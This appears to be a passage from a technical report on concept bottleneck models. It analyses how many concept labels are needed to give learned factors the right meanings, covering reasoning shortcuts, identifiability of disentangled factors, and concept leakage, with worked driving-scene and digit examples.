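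Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that finite-sample guarantees of this kind don't cover combinations of concepts missing from the training data.

### Labels on intermediate steps

Concept labels also resemble a chain of thought (CoT), the written steps that some language models learn from along with final answers. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much these steps help a learner tell correct functions from incorrect ones.

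Let H be a finite set of functions, each of which turns an input into both steps and an answer, and let h* be the correct one. For any other function h, let q(h) be the probability that h and h* agree on both the steps and the answer for a random input. The CoT information at error level ε is

I(ε) = the smallest value of −ln q(h) among all h whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

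If h* is in H and the labels are correct, a function that fits m random examples has an answer error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

m ≥ [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)] / I(ε).

The proof follows that of the basic bound, with I(ε) replacing ρ and the number of functions replacing the number of shortcuts. If a function h is wrong too often, it fits all m examples with probability q(h)^m, which is at most e^(−m × I(ε)). Summing this bound over the functions in H gives the result.

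Suppose H has 1,000 functions, and every function with an answer error above 1% also gets the steps or the answer wrong on at least half of all inputs. Then I(0.01) is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, and 15 examples with steps are enough for 95% confidence. The standard bound for answers alone gives 991 examples (own arithmetic). The gain disappears if the steps are unrelated to the answers, while a single example is enough if each chain of steps reveals the whole function.

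Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If m is below ln(1/δ)/I(ε), then with probability at least δ some function with an answer error of at least ε still fits every example. Both bounds assume that H contains a function that reproduces both the steps and the answers. If functions in H can reproduce the answers but never the annotated steps, training on the steps can be worse than ignoring them, because every function in H fits the steps equally badly.

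Altabaa and colleagues measure error only on the final answer throughout. They use mistakes in the steps during training but don't penalise them at test time, so their measure is unsuitable for deciding whether a concept has the right meaning. In the driving task with a fixed traffic rule, all 27 candidate meanings give perfect answers, so none of them belongs to the set over which I(ε) takes its minimum. A learner that aims only for correct answers can therefore stop without any concept labels and keep the swapped extractor.

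To bound the error on the concepts, the minimum would have to be taken over functions whose steps or answers are wrong on more than ε of inputs, which gives ln(|H|/δ)/ε, the basic bound with ε in place of ρ (own derivation). Altabaa and colleagues give the same dependence on |H| and ε for methods that bound the error on the steps directly, and note that for finite classes this is no faster than learning from answers alone. Step labels can reduce the number of examples needed to learn the answers because a function that rarely gets the answer wrong may often get the steps wrong. Concept labels don't help in this way with learning the same concepts, because a rare concept error doesn't come with a more frequent error that those labels could reveal.

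## Attaching names to factors already separated by unlabelled data

An extractor that already separates its concepts needs few labels. In the parity task, three labelled examples were enough once each output read a single bit. A street scene isn't already divided like that, but a developer can sometimes separate it by training a network on unlabelled images until each output follows one underlying property of the scene, such as whether a light is red. Researchers call these properties factors of variation, or factors for short. The unlabelled images don't show which output should be named "pedestrian", or whether its high values mean that a pedestrian is present or absent. The developer then uses a small set of labelled examples to determine both.

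This route requires assumptions about how the data was generated, rather than task labels or a traffic rule, because unlabelled data alone can't separate the factors.

### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this for two or more continuous factors that vary independently. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix such factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, yet the joint distribution stays the same. A model built on the new factors can undo the mixing before it generates an image, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original model. A learner that sees only images has no basis for choosing between the two models.

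For two independent factors z₁ and z₂ with standard normal distributions, a rotation by 45 degrees is enough:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables, but changing z₁ changes both. If the factors have other distributions, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back (own example).

The theorem requires continuous factors, but yes/no concepts have the same problem. Suppose half of all scenes contain a red light and half contain a pedestrian, independently. A network could have one output for "red light" and another for "either a red light or a pedestrian, but not both". Together, these outputs determine whether a pedestrian is present. They are also independent and each is 1 in half of all scenes, so their statistics are identical to those of the correct concepts (own example).

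Locatello and colleagues conclude that separation requires a learner that favours some solutions over others, and data for which the favoured solution is the true one. Separation could still work in practice, they allow, since real data may have structure that a learner can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods that relied mainly on making the learned factors independent. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

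### What causal representation learning assumes

Causal representation learning assumes that an unknown mixing function produces each observation from hidden factors, which may influence one another. The learner tries to invert that function. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, list the extra assumptions that make this possible. Some methods need sequences over time, or data from interventions that directly change particular factors. Others restrict the distribution of the factors or the form of the mixing function, for example by requiring it to be piecewise linear.

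Such an assumption can help when the learner sees video of the street scene. Suppose the light turns red while a pedestrian stays on the road. Only one output changes in the correct representation, but both change in the representation that has "exactly one of the two hazards" as an output. A learner that assumes most changes affect few factors will prefer the correct representation (own example).

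Even with these assumptions, the factors usually come back in an unknown order, and each may have gone through some transformation of its own. If M₁, …, M_d are the learned factors and C₁, …, C_d the concepts, then

C_i = T_i(M_π(i)),

where π gives the position of the learned factor that belongs to concept i, and T_i is an invertible function of that factor alone. Researchers say that the factors are identifiable up to order and a one-variable transformation. For a yes/no concept, T_i can only leave the value unchanged or flip it. For a continuous concept such as an object's size, it could stretch the scale, bend it or reverse it.

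Stronger assumptions leave less for the labels to settle. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) considers non-negative factors with exponential distributions within each class, and adds conditions on their entropy and variance. Its theorem identifies the factors up to their order and a positive scale for each one, so no factor's sign can be reversed. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) studies factors with finitely many values. Its proof rules out relabelling the values within each factor, so only the order of the factors remains ambiguous. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses the explanation with the fewest links between classes and concepts, and recovers the pattern of links up to the order of the concepts.

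Concept labels can also help separate the factors. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) points out that an earlier method, CausalVAE, depends on them. The paper's own method replaces the labels with the assumption that each factor is a function of its causes plus independent noise. That assumption may not hold for a particular dataset, and if it doesn't, labels are needed to help separate the factors as well as name them.

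### How few labels can be enough

Suppose a model has used unlabelled data to separate d yes/no factors perfectly, and only their order and polarity are unknown. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example of wrong polarity, in which a model's concept with the Latin name for one means the same as the English concept "zero", and vice versa. The paper fixes this by matching the concepts using a probe and then swapping the Latin names.

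For d factors, there are d! orders and 2^d combinations of polarities, which gives about 3.7 billion candidate meanings for ten factors. A very small number of labelled examples can decide between them. Across n fully labelled examples, the values of each learned factor form a string of n bits, as do the values of each concept. Each concept must have either the same string as its own factor or that string with every bit flipped. The labels therefore settle both order and polarity as long as no two factors have equal or opposite strings.

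The 2^n possible strings form 2^(n−1) pairs of opposites, and each factor needs a pair to itself. This requires 2^(n−1) ≥ d, so the smallest possible number of fully labelled examples is

n = 1 + ⌈log₂ d⌉.

A developer who can find suitable examples needs no more than that. For four factors, examples with the learned values 0000, 0011 and 0101 give the factors the strings 000, 001, 010 and 011, no two of which are identical or opposite. Ten factors need five examples and a thousand need 11. The developer can choose the examples before getting any labels, because the choice depends only on the learned values (own derivation).

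Choosing examples at random requires slightly more of them. If the factors are independent and each is present half the time, two given factors have equal or opposite strings over n examples with probability 2^(1−n). Ten factors form 45 pairs, so the chance that any pair is still ambiguous is at most 45 × 2^(1−n). With 11 examples this is 4.4%, which is low enough for 95% confidence. For a thousand factors, the same bound requires 25 examples (own arithmetic).

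Correlated factors need more labels, as do the rare street scenes in the previous section. If two factors agree in 95% of scenes, distinguishing them with 95% confidence takes 59 random examples (own arithmetic), unless the developer selects examples on which they disagree.

### Matching continuous factors to concepts

Fokkema and colleagues extend the approach to continuous factors and noisy labels. They assume perfect separation, so each concept depends on exactly one learned factor. To allow for curved relationships, they convert each factor into p features, such as the pieces of a spline, and model the concept as a weighted sum of these features plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With p = 1, the relationship is a straight line.

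Each concept has p weights for every factor, and in truth only the weights for its own factor differ from zero. An estimator called the Group Lasso uses this fact. For concept i, let **C**_i be the vector of its n labels, Φ the matrix of features for the same n examples, and β^j the block of weights for factor j. The Group Lasso chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n) ‖**C**_i − Φβ‖² + λ√p × (‖β¹‖ + … + ‖β^d‖),

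where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the labels. The second penalises the length of each block and tends to set whole blocks to zero, and λ controls how strongly it does so.

The longest block then indicates which factor belongs to the concept. But the estimator treats each concept separately, so two concepts may get the same factor. Suppose (own example) concept 1 has blocks of length 0.9 for factor 1 and 0.2 for factor 2, while concept 2 has 0.6 and 0.5. Factor 1 has the longest block for both concepts. Fokkema and colleagues therefore select the one-to-one matching with the largest total length. Matching concept 1 to factor 1 and concept 2 to factor 2 gives a total of 1.4, while the reverse gives 0.8. Standard algorithms find the best matching in time proportional to d³, without trying every matching.

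The method fails if two factors are perfectly correlated, because the labels then fit either one equally well. The theorem therefore assumes that the factors correlate only weakly in the labelled examples. After rescaling, the correlation between corresponding features of two different factors must be at most 1/(14a) for some a greater than 1, and the correlation between non-corresponding features must be at most 1/(14ap). With one feature per factor, every correlation must therefore be below 1/14, or about 0.07, but concepts in real scenes often correlate far more strongly.

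Fokkema and colleagues provide a second estimator for transformations that no fixed set of features can represent. It uses kernels, which measure the similarity between examples. They prove that it finds the right order as the number of labels goes to infinity, but give no bound for a finite number of labels.

### The label bound

With a suitable λ, Theorem 4.2 guarantees that every estimated block for a concept lies close to its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ/d. Let E be the largest error allowed in any block. Across all d concepts, the guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labelled examples satisfies

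n ≥ 64c²σ² × [p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)] / E²,

where c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)).

To guarantee the right order, the theorem requires the right factor's true block to be more than twice as long as the error E. The true block for every wrong factor is zero, so the estimate of that block can't be longer than E, while the estimate for the right factor must be longer than E. If the right factor's true block were exactly twice as long as E, the two estimates could tie.

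Suppose each factor has one feature and a true weight of 1, so E = 0.5, and let σ = 0.1, a = 2 and δ = 0.05. Then c is about 4.43, and the bound gives about 2,500 examples for ten concepts and 4,500 for a thousand (own arithmetic). Multiplying the number of concepts by 100 less than doubles the number of examples, because d appears only inside the logarithm. But annotators still have to label every concept in each example, so the total rises from about 25,000 labels to about 4.5 million. Noise matters more than d, since doubling σ quadruples the number of examples.

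The bound is very conservative. With these numbers, the correct factor has a correlation of about 0.995 with its concept. In a random sample of just 20 examples, an unrelated factor would typically have a correlation of around 0.2, so a developer could find the correct order by comparing correlations (own arithmetic).

The limit on correlation may require more examples than the bound does, because it applies to the labelled sample, where independent factors can correlate by chance. With ten independent factors and 2,500 random examples, about three of the 45 pairs would exceed the limit of 1/28 that a = 2 implies. Keeping all 45 pairs within the limit with 95% confidence would take about 8,300 examples (own arithmetic, using a normal approximation). The condition involves only the learned factors, so a developer can check it before buying labels and pick a sample in which the correlations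 are small.

In tests on artificial data, Fokkema and colleagues found that the error in the order stayed low even when the factors were quite strongly correlated. The limit on correlation therefore seems to be needed more for the proof than for the method.

### Twenty labels or a thousand

The theorem assumes perfect separation, but Fokkema and colleagues also tested their estimator on factors that real methods learned. These methods were all variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress each input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from them.

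The first dataset is synthetic. Each of its ten factors responds to two of ten recorded actions, and a random neural network mixes the factors into the 20 numbers that the learner observes. Both iVAE and DMS-VAE use the recorded actions to separate the factors, but DMS-VAE also favours explanations in which each action affects few factors, as is the case by design in this dataset. The second dataset, Temporal Causal3DIdent, contains rendered images of objects whose position, rotation, colour and lighting change over time.

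The table shows the share of concepts that the linear estimator matched to the wrong factor, averaged over 50 runs. The last column gives R², the share of a concept's variation that its matched factor predicts, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and features | 10 examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | R² with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
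| Synthetic, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

On the synthetic data, 20 labelled examples were enough to name the factors learned by DMS-VAE. With iVAE, the same estimator assigned about 40% of the names to the wrong factor when given 20 examples, and it still made occasional mistakes with 1,000. The concepts, estimator and number of labels were the same, so the difference must come from the learned factors. The number of labels needed here depends more on how well the factors are separated than on anything in the naming step.

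If a factor predicts a share R² of a concept's variance and the rest is treated as noise, the bound implies that the number of examples needed is proportional to (1 − R²)/R². By this rough calculation, iVAE needs about nine times as many examples as DMS-VAE (own arithmetic). The gap in the experiment was even wider, perhaps because iVAE barely captured some concepts, which can't be seen from its average R² of 0.28. Mixing between factors also isn't the independent noise that the theorem assumes.

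More labels eventually corrected the matching for iVAE. With 10,000 examples, every name was on the best available factor, but that factor still predicted only 28% of the concept's variation. Neural networks trained to predict the concepts from the same factors reached only 31%, so the straight-line model wasn't the main problem. A perfect matching score therefore doesn't show that the factors capture the concepts well.

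On the images, iVAE needed fewer labels than CITRIS-VAE and had a slightly higher R². No method is best everywhere, and the results come from only two datasets.

These small label counts also leave out some information the methods used. For the images, the separation relied on a record of which factors an intervention had changed at each step. With that record, CITRIS-VAE returns the factors in the right order, so Fokkema and colleagues shuffled them to create the matching problem. They also grouped the 32 learned numbers by testing how well each predicted the true factors, which takes labels that the counts in the table don't appear to include. For each number of examples, they report the best of eight values of λ. A developer with only 20 labelled examples would have to choose λ without knowing which value works best.

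### Earlier experiments with few labels

The idea of combining a lot of unlabelled data with a few labels is older than these guarantees. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four image datasets with known factors. They used either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples, and 100 examples made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, depending on the dataset.

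They first used the labels only to choose between models trained without them. One of their scores, the mutual information gap, is high when each factor has one learned output that carries much more information about it than any other output. Scores computed from 100 labelled examples generally agreed well with scores from a much larger test set, so a developer could use them to find a well-separated model. Choosing a model this way doesn't name its outputs, because reordering them leaves the score unchanged (own observation). The developer would still need to match the outputs to concepts, and could reuse the same labels for that.

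The researchers then used most of the labels for training, with a penalty that pushed the first output towards the first labelled factor, the second towards the second, and so on. This penalty both encourages the model to separate the factors and fixes their order. With 100 labelled examples, 90 for training and 10 for choosing the model, one of these methods performed best in 70.5% of comparisons. Models trained on the labels alone did worse than those that also used unlabelled images.

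The labels didn't have to be precise. Training on them still beat using them for selection in 64.8% of comparisons when each factor had at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When annotators labelled only two of the factors, this advantage disappeared at 100 examples.

These experiments support the claim that separation can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't establish how many to plan for. The datasets are simple, with factors that vary independently, and the scores measure how well the outputs separate the factors instead of how often the model predicts a named concept correctly.

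### Pairs and rankings in place of labels

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what different kinds of supervision can guarantee. In their definition, separation requires two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A learned factor for size is consistent if the true size stays the same whenever the learned factor is fixed, and it is restricted if changing the learned factor alters nothing except size.

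Labels on one factor guarantee only consistency. Suppose a model generates shapes from two independent numbers between 0 and 1. The first sets the size, and the sum of the two, wrapped around the colour wheel, sets the hue. Size and hue are then independent, as they might be in the real data, and the model fits the size labels perfectly. But changing the first number changes both size and hue (own example). Labelling every factor makes them all consistent, and Shu and colleagues prove that they are then all restricted too.

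The same guarantee of consistency holds for two kinds of annotation that take less effort. In match pairing, an annotator provides two images that share a known factor, such as two people wearing the same glasses, without having to describe the glasses. In rank pairing, the annotator reports which of two images has the larger value of a factor, such as the larger object. Of the two unknowns in naming, a matched pair identifies the factor but not the transformation, while a ranking identifies the factor and also the direction of its scale (own observation).

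Trained models often did better than the theory guaranteed. Across 864 models of coloured 3D shapes, each trained for only one of the two properties on one factor, the two properties were strongly correlated. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the tendencies of the networks, since the supervision doesn't guarantee it. They suspect it led other researchers to believe that labelling one factor was enough to separate that factor. Their guarantees assume that the model reproduces the distribution of the annotated data exactly, so they don't show how many labels or pairs are needed.

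Finite-data guarantees have since appeared for the separation step too. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that a learner can recover the hidden factors and the causal links between them from a logarithmic number of interventions, without knowing which factors each intervention affects. Their result doesn't cover naming, and the bound from Fokkema and colleagues assumes perfect separation, so neither applies to naming factors that are still partly mixed, the case that required a thousand labelled examples instead of 20.

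## Labels when the step from concepts to answers is also learned

Most of the label counts so far assume that developers wrote the traffic rule in advance, and that rule restricts what each output can mean. A concept bottleneck model usually learns both the extractor and the rule from data, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

### How a learned rule hides the names

Let α be the extractor, β* the true rule, and β the rule the inference layer learns. The model gets every training answer right when β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every concept vector g in the training data. If α sends different vectors to different outputs, the inference layer can learn to undo α and apply β*, whichever outputs α assigns. Task labels therefore can't determine which output stands for which concept.

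The table shows two such models for the driving task.

| True scene (red light, pedestrian) | Recoded extractor | Collapsed extractor | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | go |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | stop |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | stop |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | stop |

In the recoded model, the first output detects pedestrians and the second is 1 when there is no red light. Its inference layer learns to output "go" only for (0, 1). In the collapsed model, both outputs mean "the road is clear", and the inference layer learns to output "go" only for (1, 1). Neither extractor would work with the fixed traffic rule, which allows the car to go only on (0, 0).

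With that rule, the task labels left 27 candidate meanings. If a learned rule assigns "stop" to s of the four output vectors, each of the three "stop" scenes has s possible outputs, and the clear road has 4 − s. Summing over the rules with s = 1, 2 and 3 gives 12 + 96 + 108 = 216 pairs of extractor and learned rule (own arithmetic).

A more informative answer helps less when the rule is also learned. When the car had to output 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian) and that rule was fixed, only the intended meaning fit. With a learned rule, all 4! = 24 one-to-one extractors fit, each paired with a different rule.

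### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Some of these pairs are harmless apart from the names. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept separately, one-to-one. Any other pair that fits the task labels perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

The two concepts in the driving task can be put in two orders, and each can be coded in two ways, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 216 pairs have the intended semantics and the other 208 are joint shortcuts (my calculation, using the paper's formula). The recoded model is one of the 8, and the collapsed model is one of the 208.

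Even the eight acceptable pairs don't settle which name belongs to which concept. Suppose the task is to add two digits, one network reads both digits, and the rule is learned. Every perfect fit then has the intended semantics, because the ten doubles have ten different sums and the network must keep all ten digits apart. But all 10! = 3,628,800 ways of naming the digits still fit, whereas only one would fit if the addition rule were fixed (own derivation). The developer needs to name nine digits, as with the correctly grouped digits earlier.

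A joint shortcut can have wrong concepts, a wrong rule, or both. The rule can be wrong while the concepts are right only if some combination of concept values never occurs in training. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example with a missing combination, in which a model learns whether the sum of two digits is odd from pairs that are (even, even), (odd, odd) or (odd, even), but never (even, odd). The model can reduce each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair but gives −1 on an (even, odd) pair such as (2, 7).

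There are many more shortcuts when the rule is learned too. For the parity of a sum with N = 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts under the fixed rule and about 111,000 joint ones. The paper describes this case as the digits 0 to 4, but the counts match the four digits 0 to 3 (own check). Most of the increase comes from rules that differ only on outputs the extractor never produces. Treating such rules as the same leaves about 127 joint shortcuts. With N = 8, there are about 262,000 shortcuts under the fixed rule and about 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones, which fall to about 4.2 million when such rules are treated as the same.

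### When no joint shortcuts remain

These counts cover deterministic models, which give each scene one concept vector and each vector one answer. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the task labels perfectly has the intended semantics, including models that spread probability over several concept vectors.

The theorem needs the same three conditions as the earlier result for fixed rules. One of them is that mixing concept vectors with different answers must make the model less certain. Under this condition, an extractor that mixes a fitting map with one that leads to a wrong answer on some scene can't reach full certainty on that scene, so its fit isn't perfect.

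A learned inference layer may break the condition on mixtures. The usual choice, a linear layer followed by a softmax function, breaks it for some weights, and its probabilities can approach 1 but never reach it. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the condition holds if, for every concept vector, the layer gives one answer a much larger weight than the rest. In a trained model for adding digits, the condition held for 95% of the pairs they checked, and the largest violation was about 0.001.

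The proof also assumes that only one extractor fits a given rule. In the driving task, the correct and swapped extractors both fit the traffic rule. A mixture of the two would therefore get every answer right without the intended semantics, unless the model's design prevents such mixtures (own observation).

The theorem's premise is harder to meet than its conditions. An unrestricted extractor with two or more concepts always has joint shortcuts, because some one-to-one recodings of whole concept vectors don't handle each concept separately. For two yes/no concepts, only 8 of the 24 recodings do (own derivation). The developer therefore has to restrict the extractor or supply concept labels.

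### Labels on concepts and labels on the rule

A concept label still restricts α. A developer can also label the rule by stating the correct answer for a given concept vector. The rule label "(1, 1) means stop" requires β(1, 1) to be "stop" and doesn't need a photograph. The table compares the two kinds of label in the driving task when all four scenes occur in training (own arithmetic).

| Labels added to the task labels | Candidates, fixed rule | Candidates, learned rule |
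|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 216 |
| Concepts of the clear road | 27 | 54 |
| Concepts of all three "stop" scenes | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer for all four concept vectors | 27 | 27 |

Labelling the rule reduces the problem to the fixed-rule case, where the ordinary shortcuts remain. Full concept labels determine the extractor, and the task labels then determine the rule for every combination of concepts in the data. Labelling the concepts for the clear road ruled out no candidates when the rule was fixed, but it now rules out three quarters of them, because "go" no longer corresponds to a known concept vector.

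If each output reads only one hazard, the developer needs one labelled scene when the rule is fixed. When the rule is learned, the outputs may also have the wrong polarity, so the developer needs two, for instance the clear road and a red light on its own. This agrees with the earlier formula for naming separated factors, 1 + ⌈log₂ d⌉, which gives 2 when d = 2.

Concept labels don't determine how the learned rule from concepts to answers treats combinations missing from training. If red lights and pedestrians always appeared together, an extractor trained with perfect concept labels could identify both correctly while the rule ignored one of them. Labelling each missing combination with its correct answer would determine the rest of the rule.

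Bortolotti and colleagues first tested concept bottleneck models trained with task labels alone, and averaged the results over five runs. They used concept labels on the test data to match the models' unnamed outputs to the true concepts, so the concept scores below don't reflect the difficulty of naming those outputs. To score the learned rule, they gave it the true concepts, reordered according to the same matching. All scores are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

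| Task | Answers | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Scenes of simple objects (Clevr) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Real driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The sum task has no joint shortcuts, and the models learned both the concepts and the step from concepts to answers almost perfectly. On the parity task, several of the models tested used only two of the ten digit values, which is enough to separate even from odd. The driving result is harder to interpret because the models also did poorly on the answers.

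A second experiment used the incomplete parity data described above and tested the models on the missing pairs, in which an even digit comes before an odd one.

| Labels added to the task labels | Answers, familiar pairs | Answers, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last row suggests that the rule labels covered the new pairs, since a model with correct concepts can already learn the rule on the familiar pairs from the task labels. If so, rule labels alone should also have been enough for correct answers. The true rule ignores the order of the digits, so a model that had learned it and fitted the (odd, even) pairs would have to get the (even, odd) pairs right too (own derivation). The models evidently didn't fit all the rule labels, much as DeepProbLog earlier failed to fit its labels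 for 4 and 9.

Partial concept labels did little in the same setting. The concept score was still 0.07 with a fifth of the digit pairs fully labelled. On the complete parity data, more concept labels improved both the concepts and the rule, but reconstruction and an entropy term did not help.

### Extra information in a correct concept

So far, this report has treated a concept as either right or wrong. Most concept bottleneck models, however, pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. This score can be on the correct side of 0.5 for every example and still carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage.

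Suppose the red-light score is 0.9 when a light is red. When no light is red, it is 0.3 if there is a pedestrian and 0.1 if the road is clear. The score matches every concept label when rounded to 0 or 1. Yet the inference layer can get every answer right by stopping the car whenever this score is above 0.2, without using the pedestrian output. If a supervisor then corrects the red-light score from 0.3 to 0 in a scene with only a pedestrian, the car drives on (own example).

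Training on concept labels penalises a score of 0.3 when the label is 0, and a perfect fit would remove the leak. In practice the fit is imperfect, and how imperfect depends partly on the training scheme. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. Independent training fits the extractor and the inference layer separately, using true concept values for both. Sequential training fits the extractor first and then trains the inference layer on its predictions. Joint training fits both together and weights the concept error by a factor λ, so when λ is small, the penalty for a leak that improves the answers is also small.

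Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the schemes by giving knee x-ray models one clinical concept at a time. A predictor given that concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their single concept score evidently carried much of the information that the other nine would have supplied. Sequential and independent models performed much more like the predictor with the true concept, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

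The same problem can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model sequentially to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore always absent and useless for the task, but the model's scores for them still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

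The extractor had never received a parity label. Its scores leaked because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Images of different digits lie at different distances, so the scores preserve some of the data's layout, which the inference layer can use. This happens even with meaningless concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random and treated each split as a concept, 100 soft scores predicted parity with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for yes/no values.

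A complete set of labelled concepts didn't prevent leakage either. Another test used three independent yes/no concepts, and the answer was whether at least two were present. Each output of a jointly trained model identified its own concept almost perfectly, but it also predicted each of the other two with an AUC of about 0.65. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one, so an output with no information about the other concepts would have scored 0.5 on them. Leakage increased when the model lacked one of the concepts the answer depended on.

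### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, so researchers compare how much the learned and true concepts reveal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If c_i is a true concept, ĉ_i its learned score and y the answer, concepts-task leakage occurs when

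I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y).

Interconcept leakage occurs when a learned concept carries more information about the other concepts than its true value does.

In the example with the leaky red-light score, suppose all four scenes are equally common. Knowing whether the light is red gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer. The score determines the answer completely, so it gives 0.81 bits, and the difference of half a bit is the concepts-task leakage. The score also gives half a bit of information about the pedestrian, even though the two true concepts are independent (own arithmetic).

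Parisini and colleagues trained models on a synthetic task with the same "either one" rule. With λ = 1, the first concept's scores already varied with the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of those scores was closer to the answer's than to the concept's. Across models and datasets, the two leakage measures predicted well how performance changed when someone corrected the concepts. They attributed leakage to weak concept supervision, missing concepts, concept representations with too much capacity, and an inference layer unable to represent the true rule.

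Other measures take a similar approach. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, and averages how much better the learned concepts predict it than the true concepts do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of a leakage estimate depends on the classifier used to make it. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where the amount of leakage is easier to control.

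A model can have a low leakage score even if its answers don't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer directly from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information. Each figure comes from a single training run. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) is stricter about a related case, counting any route that carries image information around the concepts as a possible source of both kinds of leakage.

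### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 and train the inference layer on true concept values. In the leaky example, 0.3 and 0.1 both become 0, so the inference layer has to use the pedestrian output. This can lower accuracy only slightly if the concepts are sufficient for the task. Margeloiu and colleagues didn't round the scores, but with all ten x-ray concepts they report an error of 0.44 for independent training and 0.42 for joint training.

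Parisini and colleagues state that, by definition, a model of this kind can't leak. This claim is slightly too strong by their own comparison with the true concepts. If an extractor sometimes mistakes a 9 for a 4 in data without 4s, even its rounded output carries information about parity that the true concept doesn't. An inference layer trained only on true values can't learn to exploit such mistakes, but one trained on the rounded predictions can (own observation).

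*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc version of the more general information bottleneck principle. A good representation of a concept should be sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information about the concept, and minimal, meaning it keeps nothing else. Training on ordinary concept labels encourages sufficiency but enforces minimality only in the limit of a perfect fit. Making the scores uncorrelated isn't enough to make them minimal. Mahinpei and colleagues did this and could still predict concepts from outputs meant for other concepts, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

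### Swaps, cues and extra information

High accuracy on the answers can therefore hide three different faults in a concept, and concept labels deal with each differently.

| Fault | Example in the driving task | Accuracy against concept labels | Effect of concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped concept | The red-light output detects pedestrians | Low on scenes with exactly one hazard | One such scene exposes the swap |
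| Correlated cue | The pedestrian output detects zebra crossings | High while the two appear together | Only scenes with one and not the other help |
| Extra information | The red-light score rises slightly for pedestrians | High everywhere | More weight on the labels reduces it but may not remove it |

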